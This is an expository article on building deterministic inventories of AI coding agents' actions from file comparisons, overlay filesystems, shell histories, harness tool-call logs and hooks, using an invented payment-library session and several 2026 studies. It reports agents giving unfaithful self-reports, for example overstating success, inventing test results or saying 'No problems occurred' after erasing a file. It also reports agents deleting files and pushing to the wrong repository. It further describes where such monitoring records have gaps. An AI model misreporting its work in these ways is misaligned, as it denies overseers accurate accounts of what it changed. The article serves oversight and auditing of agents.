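# Deterministic inventories of AI agent actions from file diffs, logs and system tracing

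## What a deterministic inventory is and why people want one

A deterministic inventory is a list of what an AI agent did during a task, compiled by fixed program code from records of the session. Those records include comparisons of files before and after the work, command logs, traces of programs' requests to the operating system and the network, and online services' logs of the requests they receive. No language model helps write the list, so the same records always produce the same list. People want these inventories because a developer often hands an agent a task, leaves, and then reads only the agent's closing account of its work, called the self-report, before accepting the result.

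### Agents, tool calls, events and effects

After crowdsourcing 211 rival definitions of "agent", Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only produces text. The program around it, the harness, gives the model the task, executes its requests and feeds the results back until the model makes no more requests. A request to use a tool, such as to read a file, run a command or send data to a service, is a tool call. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent harness" in the same sense and points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The harness usually also keeps the session log, and when it does, nothing else writes to that log.

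A tool call is only a request, and its text can be a poor guide to what the call will change. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears out old build products and recompiles a program. A file in the project called the Makefile determines what the command deletes. In one workspace it removes a directory of build products that the next compilation will replace, but in another the same command removes the source code and the project's history. *EPISTEME* (2026), a design for checking coding agents' tool calls, notes that a command to delete a file that does not exist changes nothing. A Python script, on the other hand, can write files even when no word in the command that starts it indicates this.

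So an inventory needs terms for what happens after the request. An event is one recorded occurrence, such as opening a file or making a connection. An effect is a lasting change that the agent causes in the world, or a disclosure of information by the agent. A collector is the component that records events, such as a tracer, a network proxy or a service's own log. The numbers of calls, events and effects can differ widely. Wu and colleagues found that a typical command produces tens of kilobytes of system calls (requests from a program to the core of the operating system), nearly all of them routine, such as those that load shared libraries. The same command might have only one effect, such as deleting a directory, or none.

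The distinction matters most at the end of a task. Anthropic uses a flight-booking agent to illustrate the difference between a session's transcript and its outcome. The agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

### A constructed session

The session below is an invented running example. A developer at a small company asks an agent to upgrade the payment library in the company's web shop and to inform the supplier, the firm that sells the payment service. By the end, the agent has done the following:

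1. It has edited five source files that git, the version-control program, tracks.
2. It has written a settings file that git ignores.
3. It has read a file of credentials.
4. It has created a temporary script, run it and deleted it.
5. It has changed a test database, stored as a binary file, by running a migration command.
6. It has downloaded a package.
7. It has pushed a branch to the company's remote repository.
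8. It has thereby started a build on a remote machine, which publishes a preview of the site.
9. It has created an order through the supplier's API, the interface at which the supplier's service accepts requests from programs.
10. It has emailed the supplier: "we will take the annual plan".

In its self-report, the agent writes, "The payment library is up to date, the code is adapted to it, and I have let the supplier know." All three claims are true, but a developer who reads them doesn't learn about the order, the preview site or the annual plan.

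The ten items do not correspond one-to-one with tool calls. The five edits may take five calls or twenty, and the push is a single call with two effects, one of them on a machine the agent never addressed. Two items are less obviously effects. Reading the credentials counts, although it changes nothing on disk, because the harness returns the contents to the model and the secret is then exposed outside its file. The temporary script is gone, but whatever it did while it ran may well have lasted, and an inventory that omitted the script would contain a change with no visible cause.

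### What "deterministic" covers

An inventory is a function I = f(R, v), where R is the records of one session and v is the version of the rules, including any configuration. "Deterministic" means only that the same R and v always give the same I. Two people who disagree about a line can rerun the program, get the same line, and trace it back to an event and a rule.

An agent's actions can vary between runs even when the inventory is deterministic. If the same developer gave the same agent the same payment task tomorrow, it might edit six files and send no email. Anthropic treats this variation as normal for agents and recommends several trials for each test. Each run leaves its own records, and the function applies to each set.

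Calling an inventory deterministic also doesn't mean that its records are complete or unaltered. If no collector observed the test database, f returns a list without the database every time. Completeness (everything in scope that happened is in the record) and integrity (nobody has altered the record since) are properties of R, and people have to establish them separately. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds that an action can be in the log without enough detail to reconstruct it, as when a log notes a call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back. In the paper's terms, the action is covered but not recoverable. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant step, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent complied, however many events the log holds. In the constructed session, nobody could tell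 from an email log with recipients and times but no message bodies whether the agent accepted the annual plan.

An inventory should at least make a gap of this sort visible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which covers the operation of coding agents generally, calls for records to distinguish evidence withheld by a policy from evidence the system never captured. The same requirement applies directly to inventories. A reader should be able to tell whether the database was unchanged or had no collector monitoring it.

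The rules can be wrong as well. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions that developers recorded in their own repositories. Of its 355,942 tool calls, 1,148 matched a fixed pattern for irreversible commands such as forced pushes and recursive deletions. Anyone who runs that pattern over the same data will get the same count, but it counts commands that look irreversible, and some of them may have destroyed nothing, for the reason *EPISTEME* gives. Anthropic lists this brittleness as a weakness of code-based checks, and lists speed, low cost and reproducibility as strengths. Because fixed rules fail the same way each time, once somebody notices a fault, they can correct the rule and run it again over all the old records.

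### Three possible authors

A report on an agent's work can come from the agent, from another model, or from fixed code.

Unlike the other two, the agent has the whole course of the work in its context. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, paused coding agents at set points and questioned them about the state of the task. The agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. But a person has to know what to ask, and what an agent writes unprompted can go beyond the facts. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines the notes that agents write to themselves when a session grows too long and the harness discards most of the earlier history. In its illustrative case, the agent's summary turns one rejected request into a standing requirement for approval that is not in the external ledger of permissions. The next instance of the agent then reads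 this invented requirement as part of its own notes.

A second model can read the logs and write the account instead. This is an established use of language models in system administration, and *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of the field, holds that such summaries are useful only if they stay faithful to concrete evidence. How well models do this depends heavily on the set-up. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the session log supported claims from self-reports, then coded 99 of the claims by hand. The model found support for 67% and the human coder for 36%, and most of the model's errors favoured the agent. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, got much better results with a more elaborate checker. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful.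 The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first study used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and the second used GPT-6 Astra with a detailed taxonomy of errors. Yang and colleagues also concede that their human annotations may share errors with the checker. Still, the gap is wide enough that nobody should trust a model's account without knowing how closely that model's judgements match people's.

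*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* draws a useful distinction between observations and interpretations. A file's digest, a command's exit status or a test result is an observation, while a model's statement that the result means a dependency is missing is an interpretation. If a log stores both in the same field, later readers may confuse them. Fixed code doesn't interpret, so a deterministic inventory contains only observations. It can record that a command failed with status 1, but not why.

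Even so, fixed code can also check what an agent says against what it did. In *EPISTEME*, the agent declares the type of each call in advance, and a checker compares the declaration with what changed. If the agent declared a command read-only and a file is different afterwards, the declaration was false, and establishing this requires no judgement. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) applies counts and fixed lists of strings to whole sessions to find runs in which the agent said tests had passed without having run any, or executed a destructive command and never mentioned it.

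Fixed rules and a language model can also divide the work. The system of Wu and colleagues runs a proposed command in a sandbox, uses fixed rules to extract the command's effects from the trace, and gives the resulting report to a language model, which decides whether to allow the command. Only the list of effects is deterministic, and a person who doubts the model's decision can check it against that list.

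### What self-reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich took 5,115 sessions that had both a log and a closing report, and matched each claim in the report to an action in the log. They used rules for claims that named a file or command, and mostly a model for the rest. On average, the report referred to 9.4% of the executed actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. They then tested how much of the log could be reconstructed from the report alone, using no human readers. They gave the report to the model that had picked out the claims and asked it to list the types of action the report implied (reading, writing, executing and so on). They scored these lists against the real log using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and false items. The average score was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

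Both numbers mainly measure how short the reports are, because the matching assigned each claim to at most one action. A report with four claims about 59 actions could be matched to at most 4 of them, or 7%, even if one claim was "I updated all five files". Its F1 score could be at most 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or about 0.13. The paper says this of omission, adding that a report that named every action would be as long as the log.

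Information theory shows why any author must omit something. Suppose each of 59 actions could be any of six types with equal likelihood. The sequence of types then carries about 150 bits of information. Four claims that each name one type carry about 10 bits, enough to distinguish only 1,296 histories, so an enormous number of different sessions must share the same report. Real logs are more predictable than this and real claims are richer, but the argument still holds. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (2025) generalizes this argument by deriving a lower bound that no summarizer can beat for a given source of texts and a given tolerance for distortion.

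An inventory is also subject to the bound. Wu and colleagues show a 3.4-kilobyte report that stands for a 165-kilobyte trace, and a person needs some filtering to read a trace at all. An inventory program shortens the trace by a rule that someone fixed in advance, whereas an agent writing a self-report chooses what to leave out each time. The rule is the same whether the session went well or badly, and the program can count what it dropped.

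Xu and colleagues offer better evidence on how much of the omission is avoidable, because they tested the reports' content rather than counting references. They took 37 bug-fixing tasks, derived 4,799 questions about the state of the work (what had failed, what risks remained), and had a model answer them from different materials. The model scored 52.0% using the agents' accumulated reports, 73.6% using everything visible in the terminal, and 92.7% using the full record, including the agent's reasoning. Scores rose by roughly eight points when a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same length. So agents could write somewhat better reports without writing longer ones, but most of the gap would remain.

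Human annotators in that study examined a sample of the facts that readers had failed to recover from the reports. The largest group, more than half by weight, did appear in the reports, but with too little detail to be useful. For example, one report mentioned a test with a fake database client but omitted that the agent had written two separate scripts, and what each was for. Merely mentioning a missing fact did not detectably raise scores, but adding the evidence for it raised them by about 19 points. An inventory line that reads "database changed" would probably be no more useful than the self-report, so it needs to include the command, the file and the size of the change.

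A person cannot tell from a short report that a session needs investigating. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found omission only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later had to alter or remove the agent's code than in other sessions. This is a reason to produce the inventory every time, rather than only when someone suspects a problem.

### What self-reports get wrong

Self-reports can contain false claims as well as omissions. Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from SWE-chat against the session records and found at least one unfaithful claim, meaning a false or unsupported one, in 162 of them (37.24%). They present this as a description of their sample, not a rate for the whole collection. In a separate set of cases, where a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded, resolving the issue took an average of 4.3 more user turns and nearly 13 minutes of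 recorded agent time (the median time was under six minutes).

The breakdown of the errors suggests that an inventory would help with only a small share of them. Of the 339 claims classified from the conceded cases, 69.3% overstated success, meaning the agent said that something was complete or worked when the records did not establish it. Only 3.8% misreported what the agent had done or when. A list of changes would also help with wrong quantities and with work credited to the wrong component or revision, but including these raises the share to at most 14%. The sample may be skewed, since it contains only errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted, and a user without a log would have difficulty noticing a false account of actions. But the typical false claim in the sample is a sentence like "everything is in place", which a list of edits and commands does not contradict by itself.

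An inventory can supply the fact someone needs to contradict an agent's report. In one of the cases, the agent merged a set of changes, ran 225 tests successfully, pushed a branch and reported "Done". The request concerned a branch in a contributor's own copy of the repository, but the agent had pushed to the main repository. An inventory would have listed the destination of the push. It would not have marked the destination as an error, because it was wrong only given what the user had asked for, so the user would still have had to read that line and notice the conflict.

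## Comparing files before and after the agent's work

A program can list changes to files without following the agent, by recording the state of the files before and after the session and comparing the two. The list doesn't depend on which tool or command caused a change, so misleading command text doesn't affect it. But the method finds only differences between two states of a disk, and several of the ten effects in the constructed session leave no such difference.

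### Two states and the difference between them

The program starts with a scope, such as the project directory or the whole filesystem of a sandbox. For every path in scope it writes down the type (file, directory or link), the permissions, the size, the modification time and a hash of the contents. A hash is a short value computed from a file's bytes, and for practical purposes two files with different bytes have different hashes. This table is the baseline. When the agent has finished, the program builds a second table in the same way. If P₀ is the set of paths in the baseline and P₁ the set of paths afterwards, the program classifies each path as follows:

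- created, if it is in P₁ but not in P₀;
- deleted, if it is in P₀ but not in P₁;
- modified, if it is in both but its type, permissions or hash differ;
- renamed, if a deleted path and a created path have the same hash.

The rule for renames is the weakest of these. Neither table records renames, so the program has to infer them from matching hashes. If the agent deletes one empty file and creates another elsewhere, the rule reports a rename, because all empty files have the same hash. It misses a rename if the agent also edits the file, because the hashes then differ. Git can detect renames of edited files because by default it pairs a deleted file with a created one if they are at least 50% similar. This method is still deterministic, but an inventory ought to mark such renames as inferred.

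For a modified text file, the program can also list the added and removed lines. Such a list is useless for binary files, so the program can usually report only the new size and hash. In the constructed session, the inventory would note that the test database had grown by, say, a few kilobytes, which is hardly more informative than "database changed". To give more detail, the program could export both versions of the database to text and compare the exports, but it would need a tool that can read the format and a copy of the old file, not just its hash.

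Comparing file sizes and modification times is faster than hashing every file, but less certain. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a runtime that gives each coding agent a cloned workspace and later works out which files the agent changed. Reading every file in the developer's copy, the agent's copy and the baseline took 542 milliseconds for a repository of 1,000 files. The runtime now takes 7 milliseconds because it skips any file whose size and modification time match the baseline, unless the file was less than about two seconds old when the clone was made, since a quick edit might then leave the recorded time unchanged. Ordinary tools, such as those that unpack archives, sometimes set modification times themselves, so a matching size and time are good evidence, but not proof, that a file is unchanged. A missed edit in Aegis OS never reaches the developer's real files, because the runtime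 uses the same comparison to choose which files to copy back. If the agent edits the real files directly, there is no such protection, and the program should compare hashes.

Comparing two states also doesn't reveal who made each change. If the developer fixes a typo while the agent is working, the fix appears among the agent's changes.

### Git

Developers who use git already have a baseline in the last commit, the most recent saved version of the project. Some agents use this baseline. For example, the `/diff` command in OpenAI's coding agent Codex shows the git diff along with files that git isn't tracking yet, according to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*.

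The agent in the constructed session pushed a branch, so it must have committed its edits first. The working files may then match the latest commit exactly, in which case comparing them with that commit would show no changes. The program therefore has to record the identifier of the current commit before the agent starts, and save any uncommitted edits the developer had already made.

Even with the right baseline, git covers only part of the disk. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that it omits files outside the repository and files the user has told it to ignore, which are often sensitive or large. The settings file in the constructed session is one of these. Git also keeps its history in a directory inside the project, where an agent with write access can change or delete it, so the baseline is no better protected than the files it describes.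 Extending git to everything the agent can reach would require it to scan all those directories, hash each changed file and store another copy.

### Layers that collect writes

An overlay filesystem avoids the scan by keeping new files separate from old ones. OverlayFS, which is part of Linux, places a writable upper layer over a read-only base and shows programs the two as one directory tree. When a program first opens a base file for writing, OverlayFS copies the file into the upper layer, and the program changes the copy. When a program deletes a base file, OverlayFS hides it with a marker in the upper layer called a whiteout. At the end of the session, the base is untouched and the upper layer contains everything that changed. Docker containers commonly use the same arrangement, and Docker's diff command lists the paths that a container has added, changed or deleted.

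This catches ignored files and, if the overlay spans the whole filesystem, files outside the repository. It also mostly separates the agent's changes from others, because only programs running inside the overlay write to the layer. The developer's typo fix was made outside the overlay, so it doesn't appear in the layer.

The upper layer still isn't a finished list of changes. It may contain a copy of a file that a program opened for writing but didn't change, so the inventory has to compare each copy with its original. A renamed file appears as a new file and a whiteout. The layer also omits writes to directories mounted into the container from outside. Developers often mount the project itself this way so that the agent works on the real files, and the container's diff then lists caches and system packages but none of the source edits.

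The upper layer holds only the final result. If the agent creates a script and later deletes it, nothing is left there, not even a whiteout, because the base never contained the script.

### Snapshots after each command

A program can connect a change to the command that made it by recording the state of the files after every command and comparing it with the previous state. In *Before the First Edit?*, Varun (2026) hashed every Python file in the repository before and after each action to find out whether planning advice reached a coding agent before its first edit. A final patch can show that a file changed, but usually not whether it changed before or after a particular tool call. In the study's last cohort, 15 of 76 runs changed Python source, and the hashes showed that the first change came after the advice in all 15.

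Commands' exit statuses wouldn't have been an adequate substitute for file hashes. Varun's controlled tests include a command that writes part of a file and then fails, and others that succeed without changing anything. Replaying the recorded actions from an earlier cohort of 240 runs also reproduced the file hashes, even in the four runs where messages about a blocked network changed the text output. However, only Python files were hashed, so a change to a settings file or database would have gone unnoticed.

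Snapshots miss any change that a program makes and reverses between two of them. In the constructed session, two snapshots contain the temporary script if the agent created it in one command, ran it in the next and deleted it in a third, but none contains it if a single command did all three. Comparing snapshots can also attribute a background program's changes to the wrong command. For example, a development server that the agent started in its twelfth command may write a file during the fifteenth, and the comparison then assigns the file to the fifteenth.

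None of the three methods detects reads, because reading a file doesn't change its contents, size or permissions. Files have a last-access time, but Linux by default updates it too rarely to record every read, and the comparison program can change it by reading the file. Recording reads requires tracing the requests that programs make to the operating system.

The table's entries for the constructed session apply when the git comparison starts from the right commit and includes untracked files, and when the overlay and snapshots cover the whole filesystem the agent works on.

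| Effect | Git diff | Overlay layer at the end | Snapshot after each command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Five source files edited | Yes, line by line | Yes | Yes, with the command |
| 2. Ignored settings file written | No | Yes | Yes, with the command |
| 3. Credentials read | No | No | No |
| 4. Temporary script created, run and deleted | No | No | Only if it outlasted a command |
| 5. Test database changed | Only that it differs, if git tracks it | Size and hash | Size and hash, with the command |
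| 6. Package downloaded | Usually only the changed dependency list | The package's files | The package's files, with the command |
| 7. Branch pushed | No | Indirectly, in git's own data | Indirectly, in git's own data |
| 8. Remote build and preview site | No | No | No |
| 9. Order created with the supplier | No | No | No |
| 10. Email accepting the annual plan | No | No | No |

After a successful push, git normally updates its local record of which commit the remote branch points to, and this update is indirect evidence of the push. An inventory program that reads the record can report the push, but one that lists changed paths will show only an obscure file in git's data directory.

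### The checkpoints built into coding agents

Many coding agents already save earlier versions of files so that the user can undo the agent's changes. Several of these checkpoint systems don't cover changes made by shell commands, so an inventory taken from them could be incomplete.

Anthropic documents that Claude Code's checkpoints track edits made through the product's file-editing tools but not files modified by shell commands. They also usually omit edits by subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes the same restriction for agents that developers build on Anthropic's toolkit, where checkpoints track only changes made through three named tools. In the constructed session, Claude Code's checkpoints could therefore include the settings file that git ignores, provided the agent wrote it with an editing tool. They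 would omit the database, because a migration command changed it.

Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* describes a similar limit in VS Code. The editor's list of pending edits includes only changes made by supported editing tools, and Microsoft advises users to look for other changes in the git view. Similarly, shell commands don't trigger checkpoints in Tabnine, which also creates no checkpoints when the agent runs without approval prompts.

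Rollback in GitHub's Copilot CLI, an agent that runs in a terminal, changed during 2026. In June, GitHub described a git-based snapshot of the whole workspace, so rolling back also reversed changes made by shell commands. By late September, GitHub documented a rollback that restores only the files Copilot changed and skips files over 10 MB and any turn in which more than 500 files changed. The same documentation still includes a warning that a rollback reverts the results of shell commands, so it is unclear which description is right.

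Other products keep a shadow repository, a second git repository outside the project's own history. Google's *Checkpointing* explains that Gemini CLI commits all project files to this repository just before an approved file-editing tool runs, though the feature is off by default. Each commit covers the whole project, so comparing two commits should also show file changes that shell commands made in between, but it would miss changes made after the last commit. Nous Research's Hermes Agent also takes a snapshot before shell commands on a fixed list, such as those that delete, move or overwrite files, but it takes at most one per directory per turn. A script can rewrite files without matching any command on the list.

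Salesforce's Agentforce comes closest to a snapshot after each command, with a documented checkpoint after every tool use, including commands, and a button to compare the modified files. *Checkpointing*, from the documentation for Amazon's coding agent Kiro, describes tracking per conversation turn, but Kiro doesn't track files outside the working directory and warns that diffs of binary files may not be useful. Replit, an online development platform, controls its agent's whole environment, and its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* lists connected databases among the things a checkpoint captures.

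Features that undo an agent's work can also erase the record of it. When a user rolls back in Copilot CLI and restores the files, the program removes the later messages and tool calls from the session and cleans up the saved file changes. Any inventory based on that history then omits the failed attempt, even if the agent also sent an email during it.

### The misuse study behind YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that records what agents do to files and makes their changes reversible. To decide what it should do, they collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub issues (205), and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a government database of vulnerabilities. The reports covered 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact.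 The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to develop the categories, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

In the incidents and exploits where the agent's reaction was known, out of 207 in total, the agent carried on as if nothing were wrong in 68% of cases, recognized the harm and apologized in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for instance by inventing test results. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. In such cases the self-report is useless as a warning, and even a plain list of deleted files would have been more informative.

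The study also gives a rough idea of what file comparison can detect. Overwriting accounted for 44% of the cases and deletion for 39%, and comparing states catches both well. The remaining 17% were leaks of secrets, which it can't detect. In 42% of the cases the harm extended beyond the project directory, where a git diff of the project wouldn't show it. Of the cases where recoverability was known, 40% involved permanent loss, so a list of deleted files without copies would have come too late to help those users.

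These percentages describe publicly reported incidents, not agent use in general. People write public reports when they notice that something has gone badly wrong, which helps explain why users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this was known. In 8%, the affected user never found out, and those cases are in the sample only because security researchers reported them. The true share of unnoticed harm could be much larger.

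The researchers attributed 218 of the 290 reports to harness failures, 168 to model failures and 105 to failures of user review, with many reports having more than one of these causes. In 31 reports, the approval prompt was uninformative because it showed the user a command, such as one to run a setup script, but not what the command would do to the disk.

### How YoloFS records changes

YoloFS sits between the agent and the computer's ordinary filesystem and handles disk access for every command the agent runs through it. It puts new and changed contents in a separate store instead of the real files, and maps each path to its current contents, which may be a stored copy, an original file or nothing. This is called staging. At the end, the user reviews the changes and either commits them to the real disk or discards them. The agent cannot commit or discard changes itself.

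Each time the map changes, YoloFS appends a line to a journal. The journal has one type of line for staging a file or directory, one for deleting a path and one for renaming it, so YoloFS doesn't have to infer renames. A program replays the journal to compute the net change. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a directory `a` with files `x`, `y` and `z`. An agent replaces the contents of `x`, deletes `y`, renames `x` to `y`, creates a directory `c`, and moves `a` into it as `b`. The review then shows that `a` has become `c/b`, that `x` is gone and that `y` is modified. This correctly describes the difference between the two states, but it doesn't show that the agent deleted the old `y` and put the rewritten `x` in its place, a sequence the journal preserves.

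YoloFS adds a marker to the journal after each command, so the lines between two consecutive markers belong to one command. Each line also includes what the path previously referred to, which lets YoloFS summarize a single command without replaying the whole session. If a later command changes the same file, YoloFS writes a new copy and keeps the old one. The agent can return to an earlier state, and YoloFS records the return in the journal without deleting earlier entries, so the user can still inspect the abandoned attempt.

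This design also handles many snapshots better than OverlayFS does. OverlayFS needs a new layer to preserve the state after each command, and it has to search the growing stack of layers to find a file. In the researchers' tests, it failed at about 50 snapshots because the list of layers became too long for the kernel to accept. YoloFS keeps only the current map in memory, and ordinary file operations didn't slow down as snapshots accumulated.

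Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS can also ask the user before allowing a read. The user sets rules for paths, such as allow, ask or deny. The journal records every access that led to a question or a refusal, but not reads that a rule allows.

### What the tests found

Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 small tasks in which a routine command has destructive side effects. For example, a code formatter deletes documentation, and a packaging command deletes the source code. In some tasks the agent could have read the responsible script beforehand, while in others the effect was hidden behind several layers of scripts or in a compiled program. They tested four agents on these tasks without YoloFS, and Claude Code with it.

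Without YoloFS, Claude Code and Copilot each failed 10 of the 11 tasks. In the remaining task, both examined the code and asked the user first. Codex asked for permission to run the commands outside its sandbox, but its prompts showed only the command, so the researchers didn't count this as success. Gemini failed nine tasks and couldn't run the command in the other two.

With YoloFS, Claude Code saw a summary of created, modified and deleted files after each command. Without being told to look for damage, it recognized that something was wrong in 8 of the 11 tasks and returned to the earlier state. In one of these, it saw that a code checker had deleted two files and reasoned that this was unusual for such a tool. In the other three tasks it accepted the changes. In one of them, a deployment script had copied the source code to a new directory and deleted the original, and the agent noted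 the deletion but took it for normal deployment behaviour. Those changes stayed staged, so the user could still reject them.

The user could review the staged changes in all 11 tasks, which matters more for an inventory than the score of 8. That score measures how well one model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) interpreted the lists. The projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so each list was short and a missing source directory stood out. A summary of a real installation, with thousands of new files, would be much harder for an agent or a person to judge.

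Another 112 routine tasks tested whether YoloFS interferes with ordinary work. Each was a single operation, such as copying or deleting a file, inside or outside the project. Claude Code completed 98% of them without YoloFS and 99% with it, and its average number of requests to the user fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex also averaged 0.4, Copilot 1.3 and Gemini 2.2. Software approved the requests automatically, so the experiment measured how often agents interrupt the user, but not whether people make better decisions when they see a path instead of a command.

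In its developers' own tests, YoloFS added little overhead. Read and write speeds on a one-gigabyte staged file stayed within 2% of those of Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem. The researchers also replayed a programmer's work on the Linux kernel, with repeated searches, edits and builds. YoloFS kept pace with Ext4 except for 3.5 extra seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files, while OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS.

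In the constructed session, YoloFS would list the source edits, the settings file, the database file and the package's files, each under the command responsible. It would also track the temporary script better than ordinary snapshots, because even if one command created, ran and deleted the script, the journal would contain both the creation and the deletion, although the net summary would be empty. Whether the journal shows the agent reading the credentials depends on the configuration. By default, YoloFS asks before an agent opens files in the user's home directory, and the journal would then include the path and the user's answer. If the file were inside the project, where access needs no permission, the agent could read it without the journal recording it. YoloFS would have no record of the build, the order or the email, because they happen on other people's machines.

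## Shell histories and the harness's own log of tool calls

File comparison finds changes on disk, but explaining them also requires knowing which commands the agent ran. The history kept by the shell (the program that reads and runs commands) may contain these commands, as may the harness's log of tool calls. The harness's log is much better evidence, although it mostly records requests rather than effects.

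### Shell history

Bash, the usual shell on Linux, keeps a history of commands so that a user can find and repeat them. According to *Bash History Facilities*, the manual from Bash's maintainers at GNU, Bash reads earlier commands from a file when it starts, adds new ones to a list in memory, and copies the last 500 entries (by default) back to the file when it exits. Entries include times only if the user turns that option on, and other settings can make Bash leave out some commands. If Bash can't write to the file, it saves nothing.

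An agent's commands usually don't reach the shell's history file, so a developer who opens it after a session will probably find only their own. GNU's *Interactive Shell Behavior* lists history among the features that Bash turns on by default when it runs interactively, typically with a person typing at a prompt. Claude Code runs each command in a separate process, according to Anthropic. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent that also starts a new process for each ordinary command and reads the output through a pipe. Shells started like this are normally non-interactive and keep no history. Anthropic's *bash tool* documents a different design, in which the application keeps one Bash process running across tool calls. Even then, Bash keeps a history only if the application turns it on, and writes it to the file only on exit.

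Even if a history of the agent's commands existed, it would be a poor record. Bash saves neither the exit status nor the output, so a failed push looks the same as a successful one. A script appears as a single line, however many commands it contains. Bash also saves each command before replacing variables with their values, so the entry for `rm -r "$BUILD_DIR"` doesn't include the name of the deleted directory.

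The history also omits anything the user types into a program after starting it. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* tested this with llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on a local computer. On Linux, the shell history contained every prompt the researchers had included in a command, but none that they had typed in interactive mode. Similarly, if an agent opened a database client and typed statements into it, the history would show only that the client had started.

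### Terminal recording

A terminal recording also captures output. The recorder runs the shell in a pseudo-terminal, which is software that behaves like a terminal, and copies everything that appears there to a file. OpenDev does this for commands it runs in the background, such as development servers.

A terminal recording lets a person watch a session again, but it's hard to turn into an inventory. It is one long stream of characters, including codes for colours and progress bars, and a program has to guess from the text of the shell prompt where each command begins. Exit statuses are missing unless something prints them, and a command that deletes a thousand files may print nothing. The recording may also omit the five source edits in the constructed session, because a harness's file-editing tools can write to the disk without using a terminal.

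### The log of tool calls

A harness handles each request separately, so the start of each command is clear. In Anthropic's design, the model's reply includes a block that names the command, and the application runs it and returns the output in a second block. A log that keeps both blocks contains the tool, its arguments, its result and its place in the order of calls. OpenDev's log also includes a timestamp for each message. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, calls its session transcripts the "single richest forensic artifact" in the system because they include the agent's reasoning as well as its tool calls.

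Such a log can still differ from what the computer did. Bui describes several features of OpenDev that make this possible, quite apart from calls that never reach the log:

- **Changed commands.** OpenDev automatically answers "yes" to the prompts of some package managers. Users can also install programs that rewrite a command before it runs, for example by adding `--dry-run`, an option that makes many tools show what they would do without doing it. If the log contains only the model's original request, an inventory could list a migration that never took place.
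- **Approximate edits.** To edit a file, the model supplies the old text and its replacement. Models often reproduce the old text slightly wrong, so OpenDev tries nine ways of matching it, most of them more lenient than an exact comparison. The text in the log may therefore differ from the text that the tool replaced, and an inventory should take the changed lines from a diff.
- **Incomplete results.** OpenDev shortens any output over 30,000 characters to the first and last 10,000. It moves commands that look like servers to the background, so the model can receive a result while the command is still running. It also stops ordinary commands after 60 seconds without output or 600 seconds in total. A migration stopped at that point may have changed part of the database.

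An inventory should therefore record both the command requested and the command executed, and mark any result that was shortened or came from an unfinished command.

### Hooks

Many harnesses support hooks, which call an outside program at set points in a session. A company can use hooks to keep its own record of tool calls without modifying the harness.

In an example from Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a model makes a tool call to run `npm test`. Before running the command, Claude Code starts a hook program and passes it the session ID, working directory, tool name, command and call ID. The program can write these to a file and let the call continue. Another hook runs after the call succeeds or fails, and the program can use the call ID to match the two records.

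The data in Anthropic's example also include a description, "Run test suite", which the model supplies as an argument. This is the model's interpretation of the command, so an inventory should print the command itself.

Hooks have two advantages over reading Claude Code's transcript file. First, Claude Code may write the transcript with a delay, so the latest messages can be missing from it when a hook runs. Second, Claude Code calls the same hooks for its subagents' tool calls and includes an identifier for the subagent. But if a hook program crashes or takes too long, Claude Code by default continues with the call, which then has no entry in the hook's record. Users can set Claude Code to block the call instead, but then the agent's work stops whenever the logging fails.

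### Elastic's deployment

Elastic, which sells search and security software, describes in *13 million tool calls* how it recorded its developers' use of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. A script of about 280 lines runs at each hook and adds an entry to a local file, and Elastic's existing monitoring software sends the entries to a central database. In the two months after the rollout in May 2026, Elastic collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. These figures come from Elastic's own post, which also promotes its products.

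According to Elastic's list of hooks, one successful shell command triggers a hook before it runs, another afterwards, and a third that follows any successful tool call. The 13 million events in the title are therefore not 13 million separate tool calls. An inventory program has to merge these events or it will count the same command three times.

An entry logged before a command runs shows only that the agent was about to run it. In Elastic's sample entry, the outcome and duration fields are empty. Cursor's only hook for file reads also runs before the read, so its entry doesn't prove that the read succeeded.

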